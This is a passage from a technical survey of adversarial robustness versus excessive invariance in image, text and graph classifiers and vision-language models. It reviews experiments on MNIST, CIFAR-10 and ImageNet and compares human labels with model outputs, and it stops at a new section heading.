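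In these results, more robustness did not always mean less agreement with people. Under an ordinary ℓ₀ attack on up to 25 pixels, Binary-ABS kept 63% accuracy, ℓ₀ Sparse 45%, ABS 43% and the ℓ₂-trained network 40%. Yet Binary-ABS agreed with people more often than ℓ₀ Sparse and the ℓ₂-trained network. The ℓ∞-trained network had no robustness to the ordinary ℓ₀ attack, but its agreement was 24 points below the undefended network's.

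A more serious weakness is that every defence did worse only in comparison with the stronger undefended baseline used in 2020. In the 2019 version, Jacobsen and colleagues reported only 54% agreement for their undefended baseline on the ℓ₀ images and 0% on the ℓ∞ images. The five defended networks had the same ℓ₀ figures as in the table above, so two of them did slightly better than the 2019 baseline.

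Comparing networks that differ only in their training avoids this problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained one architecture against ℓ∞ perturbations with limits from 0 to 0.4, and the networks agreed with people less often on the ℓ∞ images as the limit rose. They found the same pattern on the ℓ₀ images after training against ℓ₁ perturbations, where the limit applies to the total change over all pixels.

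Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, repeated the comparison with another network and with handmade images from the 2020 study. After ordinary training, the network agreed with people on 80.0% of the images. Further training against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 reduced agreement to 57.9%. On MNIST, the evidence that adversarial training reduces agreement with people is therefore stronger than the evidence for the ranking of published defences.

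### A correct certificate with a misleading result

Certified defences make the conflict more exact because they prove that the output stays constant within a set perturbation limit. Zhang and colleagues published a network in 2019 with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, which means that for at least 87% of test digits, no change within that limit can alter the network's correct label.

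Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 automated images at that limit, including the ones that people had not relabelled. Its output matched the original label for 96% of them but the human label for only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 handmade images, it matched the human label 12% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

These results are what we would expect from the certificate. People changed their answer for 37 of the 100 automated images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a network that always returned the original label would agree with them on 63% and 12%, respectively. The certified network behaved almost exactly like one that ignores every change within the ball.

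The handmade images also imply a ceiling on how high certified accuracy should be. A classifier that always agreed with people would have to change its output for the 88% of digits that acquired a new class, so it could be constant throughout the ball for at most 12% of test digits. Above the ceiling, a higher score means more disagreement with people. Allowing for the small sample of 50, the true ceiling might be as high as 24%, still far below 87%. At a limit of 0.3, the implied ceiling is 74%, or about 84% with the same allowance, while adversarially trained networks reach 92% against PGD.

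This doesn't show up in evaluations because they score certificates by the original image's label, not by the labels of its neighbours. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that the reported accuracy can therefore exceed the theoretical upper bound for scoring each neighbour by its own label.

### Features that are too robust

The certified network can ignore changes of class and still do well on ordinary test digits because MNIST contains few images that would reveal this failure. Its digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so a "3" in the dataset rarely lies within 0.4 of a "5". Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinite supply of such digits might not include the images their attack produces.

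The network must also rely on a feature that predicts the class of new test images and that perturbations of 0.4 cannot alter. Such a feature is called overly robust. One candidate is the number of pixels brighter than one half. In MNIST, this number is fairly informative about whether a digit is an "8", although it is presumably of little use for recognizing eights in general. Changing each pixel by up to 0.4 barely affects the number, because nearly all pixels are close to 0 or 1 and cannot cross one half.

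A small mathematical model shows how tidying a dataset can create such features. Each input has a hidden value z, which is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the following features:

- x₁ = z/2. The oracle's label is the sign of x₁.
- x₂ equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- The other d features are noise with a slight tilt. Each follows a bell curve with mean z/√d and variance k.

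For inputs in general, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the oracle's label 50.5% of the time, so it is almost useless. Collecting a dataset removes unusual inputs, which lowers k to 1 + α for a small α. With α = 0.1,

(1 + 1/1.1)/2 = (1 + 0.909)/2 = 0.955,

so x₂ now matches the oracle 95.5% of the time. The model also assumes that a small share of the dataset's labels, δ, is wrong.

A classifier that outputs the sign of x₂ is right on about 95% of the dataset. Since x₂ is always −1 or 1, no change smaller than 1 can reverse its sign, so the classifier is still right about 95% of the time against an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.99. But x₁, which determines the true class, is only 0.5 away from zero. An attacker can move x₁ from 0.5 to −0.49 and leave x₂ alone, which changes the true class but not the output. With changes of up to 0.99, the attacker can make the classifier disagree with the oracle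 on every input.

A classifier that used x₁ would give the right answer each time, but by the usual standard its robust accuracy at an epsilon of 0.99 would be zero, because the attacker can always reverse the sign of x₁. Adversarial training at this epsilon therefore leads the classifier to use x₂. At an epsilon of 0.4, the attacker can no longer reverse the sign of x₁. If 1% of the labels are wrong, a classifier using x₁ has a robust accuracy of 99% and one using x₂ about 95%, so adversarial training leads the classifier to use x₁, the correct feature.

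Tramèr and colleagues also claim that the most accurate classifier on this dataset is oversensitive because it adds up the many noisy features, but this does not follow from how they define the data. The label errors are random, so once x₁ is known, the other features contain no further information about the label. The most accurate classifier can therefore use x₁ alone and withstand any change smaller than 0.5. The claim would hold if the errors affected x₁, since the other features could then help correct them. The result about x₂ does not depend on this claim.

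### Would a smaller epsilon avoid the problem?

An epsilon of 0.3 or 0.4 is very large for MNIST. At 0.4, an attacker can reduce the contrast between black and white to the difference between 0.4 and 0.6, and at 0.5 the attacker could turn every digit into the same uniform grey. This could mean that adversarial training is harmless and that researchers chose too large an epsilon. The geometric argument partly supports this explanation. If epsilon is smaller than ε*(x) for every image x, no allowed perturbation changes an image's true class, so minimizing the objective never requires the classifier to give a wrong answer.

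In experiments, however, Tramèr and colleagues reported that even networks trained with a limit below 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance-based attacks than undefended ones. Excessive invariance also extended further beyond the training limit than robustness did. A network trained at 0.2 got only 6% of digits right under a PGD attack at 0.3, and none at 0.4. It also did worse than the undefended network on images whose true class had been changed by perturbations with a limit of 0.3 or more.

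Neither the geometric argument nor the mathematical model explains this result, since the altered images lie outside the ball used for training. Perhaps training against small perturbations favours features that change slowly everywhere, including in directions that matter to people. The experiments do not test this explanation. They also use only MNIST, and the relevant comparison uses the few dozen images that people relabelled. A smaller epsilon is clearly better than one so large that it forces the network to give wrong answers, but it may not completely prevent excessive invariance.

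Some evidence suggests that adversarial training reduces invariance in another sense. As Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge, Engstrom and colleagues found in 2019 that images of different classes with nearly the same logits are hard to find for an adversarially trained network, though they are common for ordinary ones. The two findings are compatible because the logits can change considerably without changing the decision, and the bounded definition of 2020 depends only on the decision.

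A linear map illustrates how reducing sensitivity could increase invariance in some direction. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* considers a map with as many outputs as inputs, whose largest and smallest stretching factors are σ_max and σ_min. If the ratio σ_max/σ_min is fixed at 1,000, reducing σ_max to 1 to make the map stable makes σ_min 0.001, so the map almost ignores changes in one direction. Raising σ_min to 1 instead makes σ_max 1,000. This tradeoff exists only while the ratio stays large, and training could in principle reduce the ratio.

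### Data augmentation

If overly robust features exist because the dataset varies too little, then adding variety should make them less predictive of the label. In the mathematical model, randomising x₂ and the noisy features in every training example would leave only x₁ to predict the label, so the classifier would have to use it.

For digits, Tramèr and colleagues applied small rotations and shifts, which people know don't change the class. For each training image they drew ten random combinations, ran 40 steps of PGD from each, and trained on the result that fooled the network most. This exposes the network to aligned digits like the ones their attack uses. If a shifted training "3" lies close to an "8", the network has to learn the label "3" there, which conflicts with the requirement that it predict "8" throughout the ball around the "8".

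As epsilon grew, it became harder to train a network that withstood both the shifts and the pixel changes. From 0.25 upwards, training worked only when the researchers raised epsilon in stages. This difficulty is a useful sign that epsilon has become too large for the task.

Networks trained with the shifts and rotations matched human labels on the altered digits more often than networks trained only against pixel changes. But with a large epsilon, they still did worse than the undefended network. Augmentation also requires the designer to know which changes are irrelevant, and a designer who readily thinks of shifts and rotations could easily overlook a feature such as the number of bright pixels.

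### Training on both kinds of adversarial example

Rauter and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, training on invariance-based adversarial examples. They used the automated attack to make 500 such images, asked ten people to label them, and took the most common answer for each. They started from two networks with the same architecture, one trained ordinarily and one also trained adversarially at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. They retrained both networks on the 500 images alone and, separately, trained the ordinary network on both kinds of adversarial example in every round.

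The table gives accuracy on unaltered test digits, on 100 sensitivity-based adversarial examples, and on 100 handmade images with human labels.

| Training | Unaltered | Sensitivity-based | Invariance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then 500 images with original labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial, then 500 images with original labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
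| Ordinary, then 500 images with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then 500 images with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together, human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training with the original labels failed because those labels are often wrong. If the attack has turned a "3" into a "5", training with the original label teaches the network to call a clear "5" a "3", which is the error the training was supposed to remove. The labels of the 500 images are also inconsistent, since the automated attack often fails to change the class, and in those cases the original label is right. For the ordinary network, accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%, slightly below guessing. The wrong labels must be largely responsible, because retraining with human labels left this accuracy at 95.0%. Standard adversarial training also uses wrong labels, on a smaller scale,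 whenever its attack finds an image of another digit in the ball.

Human labels avoided the collapse, but retraining on the 500 images alone reduced the network's existing robustness from 88.9% to 52.1%. Training on both kinds of examples together preserved most of that robustness. Compared with adversarial training alone, joint training lowered robustness to sensitivity-based attacks by about ten points and raised robustness to invariance-based attacks by 13.

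Which network is most accurate depends on the share ψ of attacks that are invariance-based. The joint network's average accuracy is 79.0 − 8.0ψ percent, and the adversarially trained network's is 88.9 − 31.0ψ percent. The joint network is therefore more accurate than the adversarially trained one when ψ exceeds 0.43. Above 0.898, the ordinary network is more accurate than both.

Joint training did not recover the ordinary network's 80.0% on invariance-based examples. Retraining the ordinary network on 500 correctly labelled images did not raise that figure either. The training images came from the automated attack and the test images were handmade, so the network may have learned little that applied to the test images.

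The results fluctuated during training, and after 923 rounds the joint network reached 87% and 76%. These scores would nearly match the best figure in each column, but Rauter and colleagues describe no separate set of images for deciding when to stop, so they may have picked a round when the scores happened to be high. They recommend repeating the work with more than 500 images, other networks and other datasets.

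### Attempts with text and graphs

Researchers can use a dictionary to make many edits that change a text's meaning, whereas people have to label altered digits one by one. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) uses this to study both kinds of error in language models. In one task, a model decides whether two questions are duplicates. Replacing "difference" with "sameness" in a question about analogue and digital systems should mean that the pair no longer counts as duplicates, but a model still labelled it that way with 97.6% confidence.

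Their proposed training method adds a contrastive loss, which pulls some pairs of internal representations together and pushes others apart. In one version, the loss for a sentence x is

max(0, d(x, x_syn) + m − d(x, x_ant)),

where x_syn replaces words with synonyms, x_ant replaces a word with an antonym, and d is the distance between representations. The loss is zero once the antonym version is further from the original than the synonym version by a margin of at least m.

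The next table shows results for the language model BERT on classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SAFER is a certified method that trains on random synonym replacements, and A2T is conventional adversarial training.

| Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack succeeds | Antonym attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
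| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Contrastive | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER has the same trade-off as the digits, since fewer synonym attacks succeed but more antonym attacks do. A2T does not, and on the question task it reduced the success rate of antonym attacks on BERT from 44.9% to 36.3%. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negations instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off on the question task but no significant one on the sentence task. So training against small changes of wording does not always increase invariance to changes of meaning.

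The contrastive method did better than ordinary training against both attacks, though SAFER and A2T did better against the synonym attack. The contrastive method had somewhat of an advantage against the antonym attack because its model was trained on antonym replacements. That attack also relies on antonyms changing the correct answer, which Chen and colleagues say is usually but not always true.

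This method would be difficult to transfer to images, partly because images have no dictionary of antonyms. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* suggests that contrastive training might work if a class's region of high confidence extended towards just one other class. But these regions appear to extend towards images of every other class, so there could be too many pairs to separate in practice.

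Another option is to sort the images in the ball before training on them. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) divides the ball around an image into a part where the oracle's label stays the same and a part where it changes. This division depends on the image and the perturbation limit, not on the classifier, so one could in principle train the classifier to give a constant output only in the first part. In practice, this again requires estimating the oracle's answers.

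In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) generated artificial networks of 1,000 nodes in two classes, with links more common within a class than between classes. An attacker adds links between a chosen node and nodes of the other class. Because the rule that generated the data is known, researchers can calculate when the other class becomes more probable for that node and is therefore the right answer.

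A node's correct class often changes early in an attack. In one setting, an attacker who could add two more links than the node already had could change the more probable class of 99.4% of nodes, but a standard graph classifier often kept its output. In another setting, 30.3% of the classifier's measured robustness consisted of links that it tolerated after the correct answer had changed. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. Spreading the known labels of other nodes along the links lowered the figure to 20.9% without reducing accuracy. This test used a deliberately weak attack. With a stronger one, the standard classifier's figure was 11.4%.

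Gosch and colleagues also proved that accuracy and robustness do not conflict if the definition of robustness accounts for changes of class. They add two penalties to the ordinary error, one for changing the output when the most probable class stays the same and one for keeping it when that class changes. The best possible classifier changes its output exactly when the most probable class changes, so it incurs neither penalty. Any classifier that minimises the total is therefore as accurate as possible, whatever the weight of the penalties.

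The trade-off between the two kinds of adversarial example therefore comes from defining robustness by a misaligned norm, and a classifier that always agreed with the oracle would resist both. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) makes a similar argument about robustness and accuracy. Its definition of robustness requires the output near each image to change in the same way as the correct answer, rather than stay constant. In practice, however, a trade-off remained when training data was limited.

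## Does the trade-off appear on natural images?

Perturbations of the size commonly used for CIFAR-10 can change what some photographs show, so photographs meet one condition for the trade-off. It is less clear whether adversarial training causes networks to give the same output after such changes. On MNIST, researchers changed the digits and then counted how often each network's output stayed the same. In most experiments on photographs, researchers search for changes that alter a network's output, so they cannot find changes that leave it the same.

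### Replacing an object within a norm ball

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* gives two examples from ImageNet. An edit of ℓ₂ size 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, and one of size 22 replaces a hermit crab with a strawberry. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier whose output stayed constant under all changes up to that size would correctly ignore the noise, but it would also miss the change of object.

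Researchers usually train ImageNet networks against much smaller perturbations. A common ℓ₂ limit is 3, for images of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1. If an edit changes every value in a patch by 0.3, an ℓ₂ size of 3 allows a patch of about 6 by 6 pixels, while a size of 19 allows about 37 by 37. Such an edit could therefore replace only a tiny object within the usual limit. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the trade-off is not yet apparent on ImageNet, and explain that nobody can train ImageNet networks to resist more than very small perturbations.

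Tramèr and colleagues are more concerned about CIFAR-10, where some defences aim to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of 32/255. Earlier work had used perturbations of that size to gradually turn images of one class into images of another, and a different group had reliably misled human labellers with perturbations of 25/255. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that these defences may already be too invariant, but they did not test them on images whose class had changed.

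### Perturbations that change what people see

Pasting a pineapple into an image changes more of it than is needed to change its class. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, searched for smaller changes by following the gradients of a ResNet-50. They altered photographs from nine broad categories, such as "dog", "bird" and "crab", to make the network either stop giving the correct answer or give a particular wrong one. They then showed people each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose one of the nine categories. The study had 119 participants.

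Attacks on a network adversarially trained with an ℓ₂ limit of 3 had a large effect on people's answers, while attacks on an ordinary network had almost none. At a perturbation size of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack targeted a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real photograph of the target category, under the same size limit, had almost no effect. Showing the attacked images for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

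The 60% is stronger evidence of a new class than the 90%, because participants could not answer "none of these" and some of the images that lost their original category may have become unrecognisable.

A classifier with a constant output in a ball of radius 30 would therefore disagree with people about most photographs. But that radius is ten times the training limit of 3, and it typically changes each pixel value by about 20 on the 0-to-255 scale. Even the most effective attacks needed a size of about 9 before people chose the intended category 10% of the time. These results give little reason to think that a ball of radius 3 often contains a clear picture of another class.

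The adversarially trained networks were not excessively invariant on these images either. A second network of the same type, which the attack had not used, changed its answers at about half the perturbation size at which people changed theirs, so it was still too sensitive between those two sizes. Some network might miss changes that people can see, but an attack that starts by changing a network's output is a poor way to find one.

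### CIFAR-10 images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that perturbations within 8/255, the standard ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10, can change an image's class. Their best network classified 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, it classified 73.71% correctly, a record at the time, and failed on the other 2,629 images.

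Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of those images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the whole test set, were invalid.

About 39% of the invalid images (roughly 284) were "deceptive", meaning that the network and most of the human judges gave the same wrong label. The rest were "ambiguous" and showed no clear object, so they are closer to the garbage class.

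The benchmark counts the network's answers on the deceptive images as errors, although those answers match what most of the judges saw. The images would be invariance-based adversarial examples only for a network that kept the original labels, and that network would score higher on the benchmark.

If the 727 judgements are correct, a network that always agreed with people could score at most 92.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an average person would score 90.5%, assuming people can correctly label all the images the network got right. They also fitted curves to the results of networks of different sizes trained on different amounts of data, and predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%.

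The problem is therefore milder on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST at a limit of 0.4, where a certified network scored far above the ceiling implied by people's labels. The score of 73.7% is well below the estimated ceiling for CIFAR-10, so it alone does not imply that the network ignores changes of class.

The true ceiling could be lower, because AutoAttack searches only for images that change the network's output. Suppose the ball around one of the other 7,371 photographs contains a clear picture of another class, but the network's output stays the same throughout the ball. The benchmark would count this as a success, and no human judge would see the new picture. The study would therefore miss the images most relevant to excessive invariance.

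The human evidence is also limited. All three people belonged to the research team, and the sample included 632 photographs that the network misclassified even without an attack, some of which may have been hard for people too. But the same people were about 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, so the difficulty of the original photographs does not explain the whole result.

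Bartoldson and colleagues also looked at the weaker attack they used during training. It turned one photograph of a horse into an image that could pass for either a horse or a dog, but the training label remained "horse". A single example does not show how often this happens.

### Training at a larger limit

*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* describes perturbations of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as imperceptible, but the deceptive images contradict this. The difference may be that Bartoldson and colleagues attacked a more robust network. Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on adversarially trained networks affect people far more than attacks on ordinary ones.

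At a limit of 16/255, Addepalli and colleagues (2022) agree that some attacked images start to show another class. In one of their examples, a frog comes to look partly like a deer, but ordinary adversarial training would still teach the classifier to answer "frog". Their alternative, oracle-aligned adversarial training, proceeds the same way until the limit reaches 12/255, then alternates between two kinds of training step.

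One kind uses an attack that may change the class. The network learns to match a mixture of two of its own predictions,

α f(x) + (1 − α) f(x′),

where f gives the class probabilities, x is the original image and x′ is a strongly perturbed version. If the network gives "frog" a probability of 90% for the original and 10% for the strongly perturbed image, and α is 0.75, the target for "frog" is 70%. The network can therefore become less certain as the frog disappears.

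The other kind of step is meant to keep the class the same. It penalises the attack for increasing LPIPS, a distance calculated from a network's activations that agrees fairly well with people's judgements of similarity. The target is just f(x), because the attacked image probably still shows a frog.

The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after different kinds of training. The gradient attack is stronger than the Square attack, but it often changes what the image shows. The Square attack uses random search and usually leaves the object recognisable.

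| Training | Unaltered | Gradient attack, 8/255 | Gradient attack, 16/255 | Square attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial, limit 8/255 | 81.1% | 49.0% | 15.8% | 26.5% |
| Ordinary adversarial, limit 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 32.3% |
| Oracle-aligned, without the mixture or LPIPS | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% | 32.0% |
| Oracle-aligned, complete | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% | 31.2% |

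Doubling the limit to 16/255 in ordinary adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by 16 points. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the drop to the conflict between the fixed label and what the altered images show, but training at 16/255 may also be harder. When they raised the limit to 16/255 in TRADES, another common method, the model became less robust even to attacks of that size, which a conflict over labels alone would not explain.

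In the last two rows, which make a cleaner comparison, adding the mixture and LPIPS raised accuracy on unaltered images by 3.1 points. It lowered accuracy by 2.2 points against the gradient attack at 16/255, but by only 0.9 points against the Square attack. This is the pattern one would expect if the complete method lost robustness mainly where the class changes, although differences this small could have other causes.

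Addepalli and colleagues did not collect human labels for the attacked images. They used the network's own prediction in place of the oracle, so the method can correct only for class changes that the network already detects. If x′ clearly shows a deer and the network still gives "frog" 90%, the target stays at 90% and training reinforces the error. They also suggest that the perturbation size at which the class changes depends on contrast. In their examples, low-contrast photographs changed class at sizes that left high-contrast ones recognisable.

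### What adversarial training does to hidden layers

Other experiments suggest that adversarial training makes networks less invariant. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) adjusted the pixels of one photograph until its activations in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 matched those of a second photograph. The result usually still looked like the first photograph when the network was an ordinary one, but it looked like the second when the network was adversarially trained, even if the starting image was random noise.

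The difference is partly due to sensitivity. In an ordinary network, small changes to one image are enough to match another image's activations, as with Sabour and colleagues' feature adversaries, but this no longer works in a network that resists small changes. Engstrom and colleagues found that they could not closely match the second photograph's activations in the adversarially trained network without changing the first by much more than the limit used in training. In this case, reducing sensitivity also removes excessive invariance in the hidden layer.

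Experiments with people support the result. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) studied metamers of natural images. According to the summary in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025), people could not make sense of metamers from the late layers of ordinary networks, but found those from adversarially trained networks much easier to recognise.

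Tausani and colleagues repeated the comparison by having other networks classify the metamers into 12 categories. Ordinary networks recognised 31% of the late-layer metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50 and 99% of those from an adversarially trained one.

A metamer need not be far from the original image, so it may reveal only some of the changes to which a network is insensitive. Tausani and colleagues therefore developed Stretch-and-Squeeze, which searches for the largest change that barely affects a class score. For example, an evolutionary algorithm produces images that differ as much as possible from a photograph of a cup at a chosen layer, while keeping the network's score for "cup" close to its original value. Maximising the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it at a middle layer changed texture and colour, and maximising it at a late layer changed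 things like the object's pose.

Twenty-five people then saw such images for a twentieth of a second each and sorted each one into one of the 12 categories. At every layer, they recognised more images from the adversarially trained network than from the ordinary one. But the advantage shrank at deeper layers, because images from the adversarially trained network became harder to recognise and those from the ordinary network became easier.

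The gap narrowed in the same way when ordinary networks were the judges. For changes in pixels, they recognised 84% of the images from the adversarially trained network and 40% of those from the ordinary one. For changes in the late layer, they recognised 72% and 78%, so the adversarially trained network no longer had an advantage. This may depend on the type of training, since the effect did not appear when both the tested network and the judges were trained against ℓ∞ instead of ℓ₂ perturbations.

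In these tests, an unrecognised image could show another class or nothing recognisable. The results are good evidence that adversarial training brings a network's invariances closer to people's, but they do not measure how common invariance-based adversarial examples are within a bounded distance of the original image.

### Why the final decision can behave differently

A hidden layer can become less invariant while the network's decision becomes more invariant. Suppose a layer contains two scores, one for how much an image looks like a horse and one for how much it looks like a dog, and the network picks the class with the higher score. A photograph of a horse scores (5, 1) and a photograph of a dog scores (1, 5).

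In an ordinary network, an imperceptible change to the horse photograph might produce (1, 5). The altered photograph would have the same activations as the dog photograph, so the layer is excessively invariant. After adversarial training, an imperceptible change might move each score by at most 0.5, and only images that look like dogs would produce (1, 5), so the dog photograph's metamers would be recognisable as dogs.

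Now suppose a larger change, still inside the epsilon-ball used for training, makes people see a dog instead of the horse. The activations change and the scores move to (3.5, 2.5), but the decision is still "horse". The image is an invariance-based adversarial example at the level of the decision, although no image of a horse has the same activations.

Adversarial training requires a classifier to answer "horse" for every allowed perturbation of a horse photograph, but it does not require the hidden activations to stay constant. This encourages the classifier to keep the same decision while its activations change. The experiments on hidden layers therefore do not show how often the decision on a photograph stays the same when it should change.

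### Images on which robust networks disagree

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared the final decisions of robust networks directly with people's in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used controversial stimuli, images designed to make two classifiers disagree. They report that Golan and colleagues applied this method to MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 2020. People tended to side with an adversarially trained network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. When two robust networks disagreed, the images were often unrecognisable.

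To get recognisable images, Reznik and colleagues searched among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. For two classifiers f and g and two classes A and B, they minimised

−log f(A|x) − log g(B|x),

which is low only if f is confident that the image x shows A and g is confident that it shows B. A typical pair of classes was "lion" and "garbage truck". They used four classifiers, all adversarially trained on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, and selected 1,008 images in total. Each of 60 participants judged 168 images, choosing between the two classes and stating how certain they were.

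On the images designed around it, each classifier's agreement with people was close to chance:

| Classifier | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 48.6% |

Participants chose the same answer as the majority of the others 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not just confusing. Even when all ten people who judged an image chose the same class, the classifiers agreed with them only 45% to 55% of the time.

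These four figures must average 50%, because the two classifiers compared on each image give opposite answers and the participant has to choose one of them. One classifier could still have matched people more often than the others did. In simulations where people's choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier reached about 86% to 88%, and none of the four came near this in the experiment.

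The forced average does not apply to classifiers that played no part in designing an image. The same four classifiers agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time when each was tested on images designed around the other three. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks on all 1,008 images. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, with a range of 60.7% to 73.2%, whereas two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more or less often.

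The 14-point gap is good evidence that robust networks place some class boundaries differently than people do. Its size applies only to these images, which Reznik and colleagues selected because robust networks disagreed about them. The gap would presumably be smaller on ordinary photographs, where such networks usually agree on the right answer.

The study does not measure the trade-off between sensitivity and invariance. Adversarial training directly constrains a network's output only within small balls around photographs, and the study's images were not made by altering photographs within those balls. If a network classifies an image as a lion and people call it a truck, the error shows that the boundary is in the wrong place, but not that training against small perturbations moved it there. The experiment also had no ordinary network for comparison.

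A direct test would follow the MNIST experiments. Researchers would alter photographs within a fixed limit to change their class, without using any network's output to choose the changes, and ask people to label the results. They would then compare networks with the same architecture and training data but different values of epsilon in adversarial training. The deceptive CIFAR-10 images show that suitable changes exist at 8/255, but a fair sample would also need changes that don't affect a robust network's prediction.

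## Do vision-language models miss changes in what an image shows?

Vision-language models often give the same answer after an image changes in a way that makes another answer correct, especially when a familiar object has an unexpected detail or when accompanying text already answers the question. The robust ImageNet classifiers discussed above choose from a fixed list of classes, but a vision-language model answers open questions, so the question determines which changes are semantic. For example, adding a fifth leg to a picture of a dog is a nuisance change if the question is what animal it is, but a semantic change if the question is how many legs it has.

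Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called visual tokens. An adapter converts these tokens into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then uses them and the question to write an answer. A change in the image can be lost in any of these parts. The encoder may represent two different pictures almost identically, the adapter may drop the difference, or the language model may receive the difference but still base its answer on associations learned in training or on accompanying text.

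The tests below use unaltered photographs, edited pictures of familiar objects, and real medical images that researchers swapped. None of the tests adjusts pixels to keep a model's output fixed, as metameric sampling does, so the failures don't require an attacker. However, most of the images are unusual ones that researchers chose or made for the tests.

### Photographs that CLIP barely distinguishes

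Many open models use CLIP, an image encoder that learns to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. A caption rarely mentions which way a dog is facing, so this training may do little to make the encoder record it. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP represents almost identically despite clear visual differences. They selected pairs whose cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text.

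They then wrote simple questions about 150 such pairs, such as whether the dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, so random guessing would score 25%. Every model tested except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below 25%, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people. A model that gives the same answer for both images gets no credit for the pair, so a model that often misses the difference would be expected to score below 25%.

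These scores are for models from late 2023. Larger versions of CLIP did better on only two of the nine kinds of visual detail that Tong and colleagues distinguished. Two open models built on CLIP also tended to do badly on the same kinds of detail as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7.

An encoder can still preserve the difference between two images when their similarity is 0.95, which corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees that a later network could learn to use. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues studied three models built on CLIP and concluded that, despite CLIP's known limitations, its features give the language model ready-to-use semantic information.

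Tong and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training a model on features from both CLIP and DINOv2. Adding the two sets of features improved the model's answers about visual details, but a large share of DINOv2 features made it worse at following instructions. Alternating visual tokens from the two encoders improved the answers without making the model worse at following instructions.

### Visual information that the language model does not use

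*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models with direct readouts of their own encoders on six visual tasks, including judging depth and finding matching points in two images. The complete models did far worse than the readouts, often falling to near chance, which suggests that the encoder was not the main obstacle on these tasks. The models' multiple-choice answers also resembled those they gave without an image.

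To find where the information was lost, Fu and colleagues tried to solve the tasks from the visual representations at every layer. Accuracy stayed similar to the encoder's, so neither the adapter nor the later layers had erased the information the tasks needed. Tuning the prompt helped only a little. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the adapter and the language model separately. *Hidden in plain sight* reports that fine-tuning the language model brought the largest improvement. For these open models and tasks, the main problem was that the language model used the information it received poorly.

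### Familiar objects with an unexpected number of parts

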